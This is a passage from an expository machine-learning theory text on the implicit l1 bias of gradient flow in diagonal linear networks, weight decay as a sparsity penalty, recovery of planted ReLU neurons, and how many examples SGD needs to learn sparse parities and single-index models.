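for every exact fit z, and $w_\infty$ is the fit closest to the starting point. Plain linear regression also ends at the fit closest to its start, but in ordinary l2 distance.

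Every weight starts at α², so the distance from the start to a fit z is

$$D(z,w_{\text{start}}) = \|z\|_1\log\frac{1}{\alpha^2} + \sum_j z_j\log z_j - \|z\|_1 + d\alpha^2.$$

As α goes to zero, the first term outweighs the others, and the closest fit approaches the one with the smallest l1 norm. The competing term $\sum_j z_j\log z_j$ is lower for fits that spread their weight over many inputs, and for a given l1 norm it can differ by as much as $\|z\|_1\log d$ between a concentrated fit and an evenly spread one. α must therefore be small enough that log(1/α²) is much larger than log d.

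### How small the start must be

The theorem makes this precise for any number L ≥ 2 of factors per weight. Let Q be the smallest l1 norm of any exact fit without negative entries. If α is small enough, then $\|w_\infty\|_1 \le (1+\varepsilon)Q$ with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\log d}{\log\big(Q/(d\alpha^2)\big)} \quad (L=2), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{L\,(d^\gamma-1)}{2\big((Q/\alpha^L)^\gamma-d^\gamma\big)} \quad (L\ge3),$$

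where γ = 1 − 2/L. The proof for three or more factors uses the same cancellation with a different Bregman divergence.

The null space property turns this into a recovery guarantee. Suppose that every h with Ah = 0 satisfies $\|h_S\|_1 \le \rho\|h_{S^c}\|_1$ for every set S of k positions, with ρ < 1. Basis pursuit would return the fit of smallest l1 norm, and the flow returns one whose l1 norm is at most a fraction ε larger. The earlier argument tolerates this excess, and Chou, Maly and Rauhut obtain

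$$\|w_\infty-w\|_1 \le \frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\Big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1+2\sigma_k(w)_1\Big).$$

For a constant ρ, Gaussian matrices satisfy the condition with high probability once n is of order k log(ed/k). Gradient flow on a diagonal network therefore needs at most a constant factor more measurements than the best stable method.

The required starting value α of each factor can be extremely small. The table gives the α calculated from the formula for d = 10,000 and Q = 1.

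| Factors per weight | Start for ε = 10% | Start for ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²⁰² |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

With two factors, ε depends on α only through a logarithm, so reducing ε from 10% to 1% multiplies the required exponent by about nine. With three factors, the same reduction requires an α about ten times smaller. Even ε = 10% allows an l1 error of up to 0.3 when ρ = 1/2.

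The proof shows that these starts are small enough, but they may be far smaller than necessary. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, found how fast the error falls as the start shrinks. Let a = α^L be the starting value of each weight, and suppose the fit with the smallest l1 norm is unique. For small a, the l1 distance between $w_\infty$ and that fit is proportional to $a^{1-\varrho}$ with two factors and to a with three or more. The constant ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on both the matrix and the fit. It is the most that the l1 norm on the fit's support can fall per unit that it rises elsewhere, when we move away from the fit along a vector h with Ah = 0.

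The equations $z_1+z_3=1$ and $z_2+z_3=1$ from the discussion of basis pursuit show the difference. The exact fits are (t, t, 1 − t), the l1 minimiser has t = 0, and ϱ = 1/2. For two factors, setting the derivative of the distance from the start to zero gives

$$2\log\frac ta = \log\frac{1-t}{a}, \quad\text{so}\quad t^2 = a(1-t) \quad\text{and}\quad t\approx\sqrt a.$$

For a = 10⁻⁶, the flow ends at t = 0.001, where the l1 norm is 0.1% larger than the minimum. The formula for ε guarantees only that it is at most 9% larger. With three factors, t is about 8a, or 0.000008, while the formula guarantees an l1 norm at most 0.7% larger than the minimum.

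A nearly minimal l1 norm doesn't guarantee that $w_\infty$ is near the l1 minimiser, because a distant fit can have almost the same norm. Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, bounded the distance between the two without assuming the null space property. The constants in their bound depend on the matrix, and they proved that no constants work for all matrices. They also showed which fit the flow selects when several share the smallest l1 norm. With two factors, it selects the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. For the single equation $z_1+z_2=1$, the flow ends at (1/2, 1/2), although (1, 0) has the same l1 norm and is sparser.

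### Negative weights and unequal starts

With equal positive factors, a weight can't become negative, because its rate of change goes to zero as the weight does. The usual remedy is to write each weight as a difference, $w_j = u_j^2-v_j^2$. The plain product $u_jv_j$ also works if the two factors don't start equal or opposite, because

$$u_jv_j = \left(\frac{u_j+v_j}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{u_j-v_j}{2}\right)^2.$$

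The theorem then applies with 2d in place of d, which lowers the starting value required for two factors in the table from 10⁻²² to about 2 × 10⁻²⁴.

The theorem also assumes that all inputs start with equal weights. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) shows that in two-factor networks, if the initial value for input j shrinks like $\alpha^{q_j}$, the limit minimises the weighted norm $\sum_j q_j|w_j|$. If the third weight in the three-input example starts at the cube of the other two, the weighted norm of (t, t, 1 − t) is 2t + 3(1 − t). This is smallest at t = 1, so the flow ends near (1, 1, 0) instead of the sparse fit (0, 0, 1).

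Ordinary random starts are less harmful with two factors, because the starting values usually differ only by moderate ratios, which matter less as the overall scale shrinks. With three or more factors, the ratios still matter in the limit. If one weight's three factors start half as large as the other weights' factors, that weight counts twice as much in the norm. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) proves that a modified l1 norm also describes the limit for general two-layer diagonal networks and deeper ones when the start is vanishingly small.

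### Slow escape from small starts

When all factors are zero, every gradient is zero, so a network that starts near this point moves slowly. Let c be the inner product between a relevant input and the output while the weights are small. With two factors, the weight grows like $\alpha^2e^{2ct}$ and reaches 1 at time of about log(1/α)/c, which is 51/c for α = 10⁻²². With three factors, the equation becomes $dw/dt = 3c\,w^{4/3}$, and the time is about 1/(αc), which is 330/c for the start of 0.003 in the table. Three factors therefore allow a much larger start, but the weight takes about six times as long to reach 1.

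Weight normalisation reduces this problem. It writes the vector of factors as a length times a direction and trains the two separately. According to Chou and colleagues, when the length learns more slowly than the direction, the network behaves as if it had started from a much smaller α. For example, suppose d = 10,000, each weight has two factors, and the smallest l2 norm of any exact fit to the data is 1. If every factor starts at 0.001 and the length learns at 1% of the rate of the direction, their formula gives an effective start of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. They warn that very small learning-rate ratios make the computation numerically unstable.

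### Noise and early stopping

With noisy measurements and more unknowns than equations, gradient flow on the factors eventually fits the noise exactly. The fit with the smallest l1 norm then has many more nonzero entries than the true w. Matt and Stöger tested this with 60 Gaussian measurements of a 5-sparse vector with 300 entries. With noise, ϱ was close to 1, so the two-factor network approached the l1 minimiser very slowly as its starting weights shrank. Even with starting weights of 10⁻⁷, it estimated the true vector less accurately than l1 minimisation did. Networks with three or more factors matched l1 minimisation with much larger starting weights.

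Stopping early avoids fitting most of the noise. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019) proved in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery* that gradient descent on $w_j = u_j^2-v_j^2$, stopped at the right time, has a squared l2 error of order kσ² log(d)/n, like the Lasso. Their default simulation has d = 10,000, n = 500, σ = 1 and 25 nonzero weights equal to 1, so the largest chance correlation between the noise and an input is about 0.2. An irrelevant weight driven by noise alone therefore takes about five times as long to become large as a relevant one, so there is plenty of time to stop between the two.

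When every nonzero weight is well above the largest chance correlation, the error improves to order kσ² log(k)/n, which no longer depends on d. In simulations of this regime, early-stopped gradient descent matched least squares on the true support, while the Lasso's error kept growing with d. The Lasso shrinks every weight it keeps by an amount of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log d/n}$, and early-stopped gradient descent does not.

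Their proof requires a restricted isometry constant of order 1/√k, and therefore about k² log(d/k) Gaussian examples. Simulations with d = 5,000 suggest that a number proportional to k is enough. Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Sparse Regularization*, extended the analysis to more factors per weight, for noisy data and correlated inputs. They found that additional factors widen the range of starting points that work and the period in which training can be stopped.

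The stopping time plays a role similar to the Lasso's penalty. To see why, suppose that the columns of A are orthonormal, so each weight evolves separately. Let the weights start at a tiny value a, and define a rescaled time s = 2t/log(1/a). A weight with final value w > 0 stays near zero until s = 1/w and then jumps to w. Its average over the time from 0 to s is

$$w\cdot\frac{s-1/w}{s} = w-\frac1s,$$

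or zero if s is less than 1/w. This is soft thresholding, which gives the Lasso solution for orthonormal columns and a penalty of 1/s. The network's current weights have no such shrinkage, which explains why they differ from the Lasso solution.

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) proves that the time average also minimises the Lasso objective for general matrices if every coordinate of s times the Lasso solution changes monotonically as s grows. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four unknowns and three equations. When the condition fails, the average minimises the objective only approximately. In the simulations shown, its objective was within 4% of the best value.

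### Finite step sizes

Gradient descent with a finite step size η keeps the multiplicative form. For $w_j = u_j^2-v_j^2$ and the loss $\|Aw-y\|_2^2/n$, each step multiplies $u_j$ by $1-r_j$ and $v_j$ by $1+r_j$, where $r_j = 4\eta\,(A^T(Aw-y))_j/n$. Each step therefore multiplies $u_jv_j$ by $1-r_j^2$, so this product never exceeds its starting value α² if $r_j$ stays between −1 and 1. At most one of $u_j$ and $v_j$ can then become large, $u_j$ for a positive weight and $v_j$ for a negative one.

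The step size must be below a constant divided by the largest true weight, or the iterates diverge. Vaškevičius and colleagues use the bound $1/(20w_{\max})$ and show how to estimate $w_{\max}$ to within a factor of 2 from one gradient step. A single step size is inefficient when the weights differ greatly. For nonzero weights of 1, 2, 4, ..., 64, each weight takes about twice as long to fit as the next larger one. They therefore double the step size at regular intervals for the coordinates that are still small. The number of steps then grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights instead of with the ratio itself.

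*More is Less* guarantees recovery from k log(d/k) measurements only for gradient flow. Chou and colleagues report that later work extended the description of gradient flow's limit to gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, under conditions on the step size. Matt and Stöger note that stochastic gradient descent with large steps behaves as if it had started from a smaller α, which strengthens the bias towards a small l1 norm.

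### Weight decay as an l1 penalty

The argument for gradient flow needs each weight to have its own factors. In a network with fully connected layers, the factors are whole matrices that influence one another. Berthier notes that the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, does not in general describe how gradient descent behaves on a product of two matrices, although by analogy one would expect gradient descent to minimise it. However, an explicit penalty on the weights leads to an l1 norm in a wider class of networks.

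Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. For a single weight written as w = uv,

$$\min_{uv=w}\frac{u^2+v^2}{2} = |w|,$$

because (|u| − |v|)² can't be negative, and it is zero when |u| = |v|. Weight decay with strength λ on a two-factor diagonal network therefore has the same minimum as the Lasso penalty $\lambda\|w\|_1$. Under mild assumptions, gradient flow converges to a Lasso minimiser, as Berthier recalls.

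When each weight is a product of more than two factors, weight decay and gradient descent alone have different effects. If L factors have product w, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squares is $\tfrac L2|w|^{2/L}$. For L = 3 this is proportional to $|w|^{2/3}$, so weight decay favours sparse weights more strongly than the l1 norm does, but the penalty is not convex. Without weight decay, gradient descent on a three-factor network still approximately minimises the l1 norm.

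Now take an ordinary two-layer ReLU network without biases,

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\max(u_j\cdot x,\,0),$$

in which $u_j$ is the vector of incoming weights of neuron j and $v_j$ is its output weight. Multiplying $u_j$ by a positive number and dividing $v_j$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The cheapest choice makes $\|u_j\|_2 = |v_j|$, so at the minimum, weight decay costs

$$\lambda\sum_j\|u_j\|_2\,|v_j|.$$

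If we rescale every $u_j$ to length 1, this is λ times the l1 norm of the output weights. The dictionary now contains a ReLU neuron for every direction, and weight decay favours functions that use few of them.

The sparsity k therefore counts neurons rather than inputs, and a single neuron may depend on all 10,000 inputs. Rotating the inputs doesn't change $\|u_j\|_2$, so the penalty doesn't favour neurons that depend on few inputs, and the lower bounds for rotation-invariant algorithms still apply.

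### Exact recovery of planted neurons

The dictionary of all ReLU neurons is infinite, but a finite part of it is enough for a given training set. On n examples, a neuron's activation pattern records for which examples its weighted sum is positive. Among neurons with the same pattern, the output on the training data is linear in the incoming weights. Let A hold the training inputs as rows, and let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with ones for the active examples of pattern i and zeros elsewhere. The network's outputs on the training data are then

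$$\sum_i D_iA\,(p_i-q_i),$$

where $p_i$ combines the neurons with pattern i and positive output weights, and $q_i$ those with negative ones. Linear inequalities ensure that $p_i$ and $q_i$ really have pattern i. Weight decay becomes $\lambda\sum_i(\|p_i\|_2+\|q_i\|_2)$, an l1 norm over groups of weights.

This problem is convex. According to *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci, 2025), Pilanci and Ergen showed in 2020 that solving it is equivalent to training the network, provided the network has enough neurons. The equivalence concerns the best possible value of the training objective, which gradient descent on the original network may not reach.

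The convex problem is hard to solve when there are many patterns. For 100 examples in general position, there are 200 patterns with two inputs and about 3.8 × 10¹² with ten. In practice, one has to use a random selection of patterns.

The convex form makes it possible to ask when weight decay recovers a planted network, meaning a small network that generated the labels. Suppose that a single neuron with unit weight vector q and activation pattern $D_*$ did so, without noise. Among all networks that fit the labels exactly, the planted one is the unique minimiser of the weight penalty if

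$$\left\|A^TD_jD_*A\,(A^TD_*A)^{-1}q\right\|_2 < 1$$

for every other pattern $D_j$. This condition resembles the one under which the Lasso finds the correct support. It requires that no other activation pattern can imitate the planted neuron too closely on the training data.

Wang, Hua, Candès and Pilanci (2022) introduced conditions of this kind under the name neural isometry. When these conditions hold, the optimum contains exactly the planted neurons, however many neurons the trained network has. For random data, the researchers found a sharp threshold in the ratio of examples to inputs. For example, the threshold is n = 2d for Gaussian inputs, a planted linear function and a network with a skip connection (a direct linear path from the inputs to the output).

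This value comes from geometry. With fewer than 2d random examples and large d, there is almost certainly a hyperplane through the origin with all the examples on one side. A neuron pointing to that side is active on every example, so it can replace the skip connection on the training data. With more than 2d examples, such a neuron almost certainly doesn't exist. In the running example, the threshold is 20,000 examples, even though the planted function has only one component. The threshold grows in proportion to d because each component has d unknown weights.

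### Recovering sparse hidden weights

Fewer examples are enough only if the neurons depend on few inputs. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci studied this case for two-layer ReLU networks with one output. They define the sparsity s as the number of nonzero hidden weights, which are the connections between inputs and neurons.

The method starts from the same convex form without the weight penalty, and fixes in advance a list of activation patterns that sparse neurons could produce. Each block $D_iA$ of the resulting matrix belongs to one pattern, and the unknown vector contains the incoming weights of all the neurons. Iterative hard thresholding then alternates between a gradient step on the squared error and a step that sets all but the largest entries of the vector to zero.

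The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and labels from a planted sparse network. It also assumes that every pattern is active on at least a fixed fraction of the examples and that any two patterns differ on at least a fixed fraction. If the matrix is also sufficiently well conditioned on small sets of columns, the method converges to the planted weights. Its memory use grows with the number of nonzero weights rather than the size of the full network.

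The explicit bounds require far more than k log d examples. To find s planted weights, the algorithm must keep at least 32s entries at each step, and the matrix must be well conditioned on sets of at least 65s columns. The bound that ensures this conditioning requires more than (65s)⁴ examples, or about 1.8 × 10¹¹ for s = 10. The number of entries kept must also grow with the square of the condition number, but the available bound on the condition number increases with the number of entries kept. With three or more patterns, these bounds are too weak to show that any choice is large enough. The theorem therefore gives a condition for recovery, but no useful estimate of how many examples it takes.

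The experiments are more encouraging. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci compared hard thresholding with iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network and repeatedly removes its smallest weights. With one neuron and one nonzero weight, hard thresholding distinguished handwritten zeros from ones with 98.9% accuracy, while pruning did no better than chance. On all ten digits with 1,000 nonzero weights, hard thresholding reached 89% and pruning 78%, but hard thresholding took about three times as long. The experiments chose activation patterns at random and updated them during training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

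## What ordinary networks need to learn functions of a few inputs

The hard-thresholding method for planted neurons uses a list of activation patterns fixed in advance. Training an ordinary network by gradient descent identifies the relevant inputs only through the gradients. The number of examples required depends mainly on how strongly the output is correlated with small groups of inputs. Sparse parities are the extreme case, because they have no correlation with any group of fewer than k inputs.

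### The first gradient on a sparse parity

Let the output be y = x₁x₂x₃, where the d = 50 inputs are random signs. We train a single neuron f(x) = a(w·x)³, in which a and all the starting weights are +1 or −1. As the loss we take −y f(x), the correlation loss, which is low when the output has the same sign as the label. Gradient descent then moves the weight $w_i$ in the direction of the average of

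$$3a\,(w\cdot x)^2\,y\,x_i, \qquad\text{where}\qquad (w\cdot x)^2 = d + 2\sum_{j<l}w_jw_l\,x_jx_l.$$

For the relevant input $x_1$, the product $yx_1$ equals $x_2x_3$. Only the $x_2x_3$ term of the expansion contributes to the average, which is $6a\,w_2w_3$. For an irrelevant input $x_i$, $yx_i$ is a product of four inputs. The expansion contains no such product, so the average is exactly zero. The first gradient therefore identifies the support if we can estimate the gradient precisely enough.

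This is difficult because the signal has size 6, while a single example adds noise with a standard deviation of about 258. Averaging over n examples divides the noise by √n, so it takes about 1,850 examples to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. To pick three inputs out of 50 reliably, the signal should be about six times the noise, which takes about 67,000 examples. As we saw earlier, 15 labels are enough in principle, and 21 are almost always enough.

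For general k and the activation $z^k$, the signal is k!, and the noise equals it at about

$$n \approx \frac{1\cdot3\cdot5\cdots(2k-3)}{\big((k-1)!\big)^2}\;d^{\,k-1}$$

examples. In the running example this is about 2.6 × 10³², whereas 118 labels determine the support. For parities, then, the logarithm in d does not survive, and a power of d replaces the whole expression k log(d/k).

Barak and colleagues found the same rate for a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Its derivative is 1 if the inputs sum to at least 0, and 0 otherwise. The gradient for input i is the correlation between this on-off function and a product of inputs, which has k − 1 factors if i is relevant and k + 1 if it is not. The correlation with the shorter product is larger. They call the difference the Fourier gap, and it is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. For d = 51 and k = 4, the two correlations are about 0.0011 and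 0.00007 in size, and the noise from one example is about 0.7. Averaging over about 380,000 examples reduces the noise to the size of the larger correlation.

### Steady progress behind a flat loss

The calculation covers one step of one neuron. To test whether complete networks learn parities, Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on problems with d = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4. These included two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 ReLU or polynomial neurons, single neurons with a sine wave or a zigzag as activation, and products of k linear functions. For every combination of architecture, problem size and batch size from 1 to 1,024, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate, except that transformers and the narrowest possible two-layer networks needed batches of at least 16.

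The number of steps grew like d to a power proportional to k, which is close to the statistical query bound. But the exponent increased on larger problems, so these small experiments don't show how many steps training would take at d = 10,000. The paper's theorem for ReLU networks applies only to even k and a special random initialization with weights of ±1. The width depends only on k, but each batch has order $d^k\log d$ examples and training takes order d steps, so the total is about $d^{k+1}$ examples.

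In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped abruptly. Three observations suggest that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) was not finding the solution by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but Barak and colleagues observed no such early success in a million runs. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and little on which examples the run drew. The largest change in any weight also grew gradually throughout the plateau.

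A simplified network shows how steady growth can produce a sudden drop. The network multiplies k linear functions, each with its own block of d/k inputs, and each block contains one relevant input. All weights start at 1. With exact gradients of the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights never change, and every relevant weight follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}.$$

For k = 4 the solution is $w = 1/\sqrt{1-2t}$, which goes to infinity at t = 1/2. If d = 400, each linear function is w times the relevant input plus 99 random signs, whose total is typically about 10 in size. When w reaches 5, 96% of the training time has passed, but the random signs still dominate and the error is 49%. In the remaining 4%, w grows past 99 and the error falls to zero.

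### Sign-based updates with about d^(k−1) examples

Barak and colleagues' theorem uses about d² times as many examples as the single-neuron estimate of $d^{k-1}$. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap up to logarithmic factors. The network has two layers, the activation $z^k$, a number of neurons that depends only on k, and output weights fixed at ±1. Each training step uses the signs of the gradient entries and treats entries below a threshold as zero.

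In the example with k = 3, their method's threshold removes the gradients of the irrelevant inputs, which consist only of noise. Weight decay then shrinks the weights on these inputs by a constant factor per step. Whether the relevant weights also shrink depends on the output weight $a$. If $a = w_1w_2w_3$, the signal for $w_1$ is $6a\,w_2w_3 = 6w_1$, which has the same sign as $w_1$ and counteracts the decay. About half of the neurons satisfy this condition at the start, and in the others the relevant weights shrink too. The remaining neurons cover all 2ᵏ sign patterns on the relevant inputs, and the network computes the parity exactly.

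The irrelevant weights shrink exponentially, so on the order of k log d steps are enough. Each step needs a fresh batch whose size is $d^{k-1}$ times a power of log d. If the updates used the gradient itself instead of its sign, they would depend on the weights through a polynomial, and some neurons would move much faster than others.

Each example gives one noisy gradient entry for each weight, so it counts as about d queries per neuron. The total is $d^k$ queries, up to factors that depend on k and log d, which matches the statistical query bound. The result holds for k up to order √d. Changing the gradients can reduce the number of examples needed, but here it doesn't make that number logarithmic in d.

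### Staircases and leaps

A parity is hard for gradient descent because all of its relevant inputs have to emerge together. Other functions of the same inputs can reveal them one at a time. Compare

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x_1x_2x_3,$$

and suppose that a neuron starts with random weights of size about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000.

For f, the term $x_1$ gives $w_1$ a gradient of constant size from the start. The term $x_1x_2$ gives $w_2$ a gradient proportional to $w_1$, which is tiny at first but becomes large once $w_1$ has grown. The term $x_1x_2x_3$ then gives $w_3$ a gradient proportional to $w_1w_2$, which is now large. For g, the gradient of each relevant weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which is about 0.0001, so none of the three can grow until the other two have.

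*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) turned this into a nearly exact criterion for two-layer networks trained by one-pass SGD, which uses each example only once. The result holds in a limit where the network is very wide and k is fixed. When a function is written as a sum of products of inputs, order d examples can be enough to learn it only if the products can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input. Order d examples are enough for almost all functions with this property. The exceptions, such as certain symmetric functions, have coefficients that satisfy exact equations. The function f has the property and g does not, but any linear method with features chosen in advance needs order d³ examples for either one.

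In a later paper, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the criterion to larger jumps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, when we arrange the products so as to make this number as small as possible. For example, $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ has leap 4, because the three products add one, two and four new inputs. The paper conjectures that for nearly all functions, one-pass SGD on a fully connected network needs about

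$$d^{\,\max(\text{leap}-1,\;1)}$$

examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that about $d^{\,\max(\text{leap}/2,\,1)}$ are enough if training can reuse examples. The table gives both figures for d = 10,000, without constants.

| Function | Leap | One pass | With reuse (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
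| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ |
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |

The last two rows differ only by the term $x_1x_2$. Adding it to the four-way product reduces the one-pass figure by a factor of 10⁸, because the network can learn the first two inputs from that term and then has only two left to learn.

In a simulation with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a sum of four products, of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The error fell in four drops, with a long plateau before each of the later ones. The network learned the first product in roughly d steps, the second and third in about d³ steps, and the last, which adds five inputs, in about d⁴.

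The general statement is still a conjecture. The proof that SGD reaches the one-pass rate covers Gaussian inputs, a particular class of functions and a two-layer network whose layers train one after the other. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that lower bounds on the number of steps needed to learn a parity exist only under specific assumptions, such as noisy gradient descent on the full population of examples.

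Even a function with leap 1 takes about d examples, rather than log d. This agrees with the lower bounds for rotation-invariant algorithms, since the conjecture assumes starting weights with no preferred direction. Larger leaps multiply this number by further powers of d. The theory treats k as a constant, so it doesn't cover how the number of examples grows with k when the leap is fixed.

The one-pass rate also assumes the examples are independent. If each input instead differs from the previous one in a single random position, the label of a parity flips exactly when that position is relevant, so comparing consecutive examples quickly reveals the support. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) proves that SGD can learn k-juntas efficiently from such random walks.

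### Trading width for data

Besides taking more examples, one can train a larger network, train for longer, or repeat the training from different random starts. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, combined all four in one inequality. Suppose we train a network with r parameters for T steps, using gradients about as accurate as n examples allow. Up to logarithmic factors, there is then some k-sparse parity that the network learns with probability at most

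$$\frac{2\,r\,T\,n}{\binom dk}.$$

The proof applies the statistical query bound to every entry of every gradient and assumes that the gradient errors can be as unhelpful as their size permits. In the running example, the resulting inequality limits the success probability to less than one in a million with a billion parameters, a billion steps and a billion examples. For d = 50 and k = 3, there are only 19,600 supports, so the inequality excludes almost nothing.

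A wide network can use fewer examples if its neurons start with few nonzero weights. Suppose each neuron starts with weight 1 on s random inputs and 0 on the rest. If these s inputs include the whole support, the neuron's Fourier gap is of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$ instead of $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so about $s^{k-1}$ examples reveal the support. This happens with probability about $(s/d)^k$. For d = 1,000, k = 4 and s = 100, about one neuron in 10,000 includes the support, and it needs about a million examples, compared with a billion for a neuron whose weights all start at 1.

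Edelman and colleagues turned this into a theorem for even k. With s-sparse starting weights and about $(d/s)^k$ neurons, gradient descent learns the parity from order

$$\left(\frac sk\right)^{k-1}d^2\log d$$

examples, which it can reuse in every step. They note that setting small gradient entries to zero removes the factor d². When s doesn't depend on d, the number of examples then grows only like log d. But the network needs order $d^k$ neurons, or about 10¹² for d = 1,000 and k = 4. This wide network reaches logarithmic dependence on d by doing the search over supports in parallel.

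Neurons can also start with only $s < k$ nonzero weights. With probability about $(k/d)^s$, all $s$ are on relevant inputs, and only the other $k - s$ inputs remain to be found. About $(d/k)^{k-s-1}$ examples are then enough to find, in one gradient step, a part of the network that approximately computes the parity.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, October 2026) gives a sharper form of the trade-off between examples and width. In its idealised model, with non-negative starting weights and fresh examples at every step, the number of examples times the effective width must be about $d^{k-1}$. The effective width is the number of independent functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the neurons, so duplicate neurons don't count. The paper's construction needs only $(d/s)^{k-1}\log d$ neurons, because the gradient for a relevant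 input depends on a product of the other k − 1, and a neuron only has to cover those. Once the support is known, a network with order k neurons can represent the parity, so nearly all of this width serves only to find the support.

The table compares the guarantees for d = 1,000 and k = 4. It leaves out constants that depend on k and, except in the row on sparse starts, logarithmic factors. The last row, which Kou and colleagues include in their comparison, is a result by Suzuki and colleagues for gradient descent with added noise, run for exponentially many steps.

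| Method | Neurons | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every support | none | at least 36 |
| SGD on a narrow ReLU network | independent of d | $d^{k+1}$ = 10¹⁵ |
| Sign-based SGD | independent of d | $d^{k-1}$ = 10⁹ |
| Sparse start with constant s | $d^k$ = 10¹² | $d^2\log d$ = 7 × 10⁶, or order log d with small gradients removed |
| Noisy gradient descent, exponential width | $e^d$ = 10⁴³⁴ | d = 1,000 |

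Edelman and colleagues also did about 200,000 training runs with standard SGD, using 10 to 100,000 neurons and 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned parities from far fewer than $d^k$ examples. Added width improved the success rate and reduced both the examples and the steps needed, although a wider network can fit more wrong functions. In smaller tests, starting every neuron with two nonzero weights worked best. With barely enough examples to succeed, training took much longer, and the networks often fitted the training set long before they predicted new examples correctly, a delay known as grokking. In some cases adding examples made success less likely, but this stopped happening at larger widths.

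They then tried wide networks with sparse initialization on 16 tabular classification tasks from the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues. Greater width nearly always helped. Sparse initialization helped on some tasks, especially when the networks trained on only a small part of the data. In some cases the networks did better than tuned random forests. Sparse initialization breaks the rotational symmetry that hurts fully connected networks on this kind of data, which may explain part of the gain.

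### Finding one sparse direction by pruning

Parities have the weakest possible signal for the number of inputs they depend on. Many functions of real inputs that depend on a sparse vector have a stronger signal. In a sparse single-index model, the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the output is y = g(θ·x), possibly with noise, where θ is an unknown k-sparse vector of length 1 and g is an unknown function of one variable.

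The analogue of the leap is the information exponent q. We can write g as a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on, which are uncorrelated when t is Gaussian, and q is the lowest degree that appears in the sum. For a neuron with weight vector w of length 1, the signal in the first gradient is proportional to $(\theta\cdot w)^{q-1}\theta$. A random w has an inner product of about 1/√d with θ, while a neuron that starts with its only weight on a relevant input has an inner product of about 1/√k. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, these are about 0.01 and 0.32.

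Vural and Erdogdu (2024), in *Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions*, used similar neurons to decide which connections to remove before training. For each input, their method computes one gradient from a neuron that starts with weight only on that input. It keeps on the order of k inputs with the largest gradients and deletes all other connections. It then takes one large gradient step on the first layer and trains the output weights.

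Ignoring powers of log d, each relevant entry of such a gradient is about $k^{-(q-1)/2}\cdot k^{-1/2} = k^{-q/2}$, while the noise in each entry is about 1/√n, so about $k^q$ examples, times a power of log d, are enough to tell relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Vural and Erdogdu prove this rate for polynomial g and k equal to a fixed power of d. To keep the signal from canceling for some functions, they add a dummy input that carries no information and give it most of each neuron's weight in the pruning step, and they treat the even and odd parts of the activation separately.

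The number of examples is therefore still logarithmic in d, but $k^q$ replaces k. For k up to √d, this count matches a lower bound for correlational statistical query algorithms, which receive only noisy averages of the label times a function of the input. Methods that don't depend on the choice of axes, including gradient descent from a rotationally symmetric start, need order $d^{q/2}$ examples in the worst case within this class. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and q = 3, $k^q$ is 1,000 and $d^{q/2}$ is a million. When k is larger than √d, sparsity no longer reduces the lower bound.

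### Reusing examples and transforming labels

The information exponent overstates the difficulty when an algorithm can do more than correlate the raw label with functions of the input. For example, y = t³ − 3t with t = θ·x has information exponent 3, because y is uncorrelated with both t and t² − 1. But y is very large only when t is large and positive, so a label that is 1 if y exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise is correlated with t itself.

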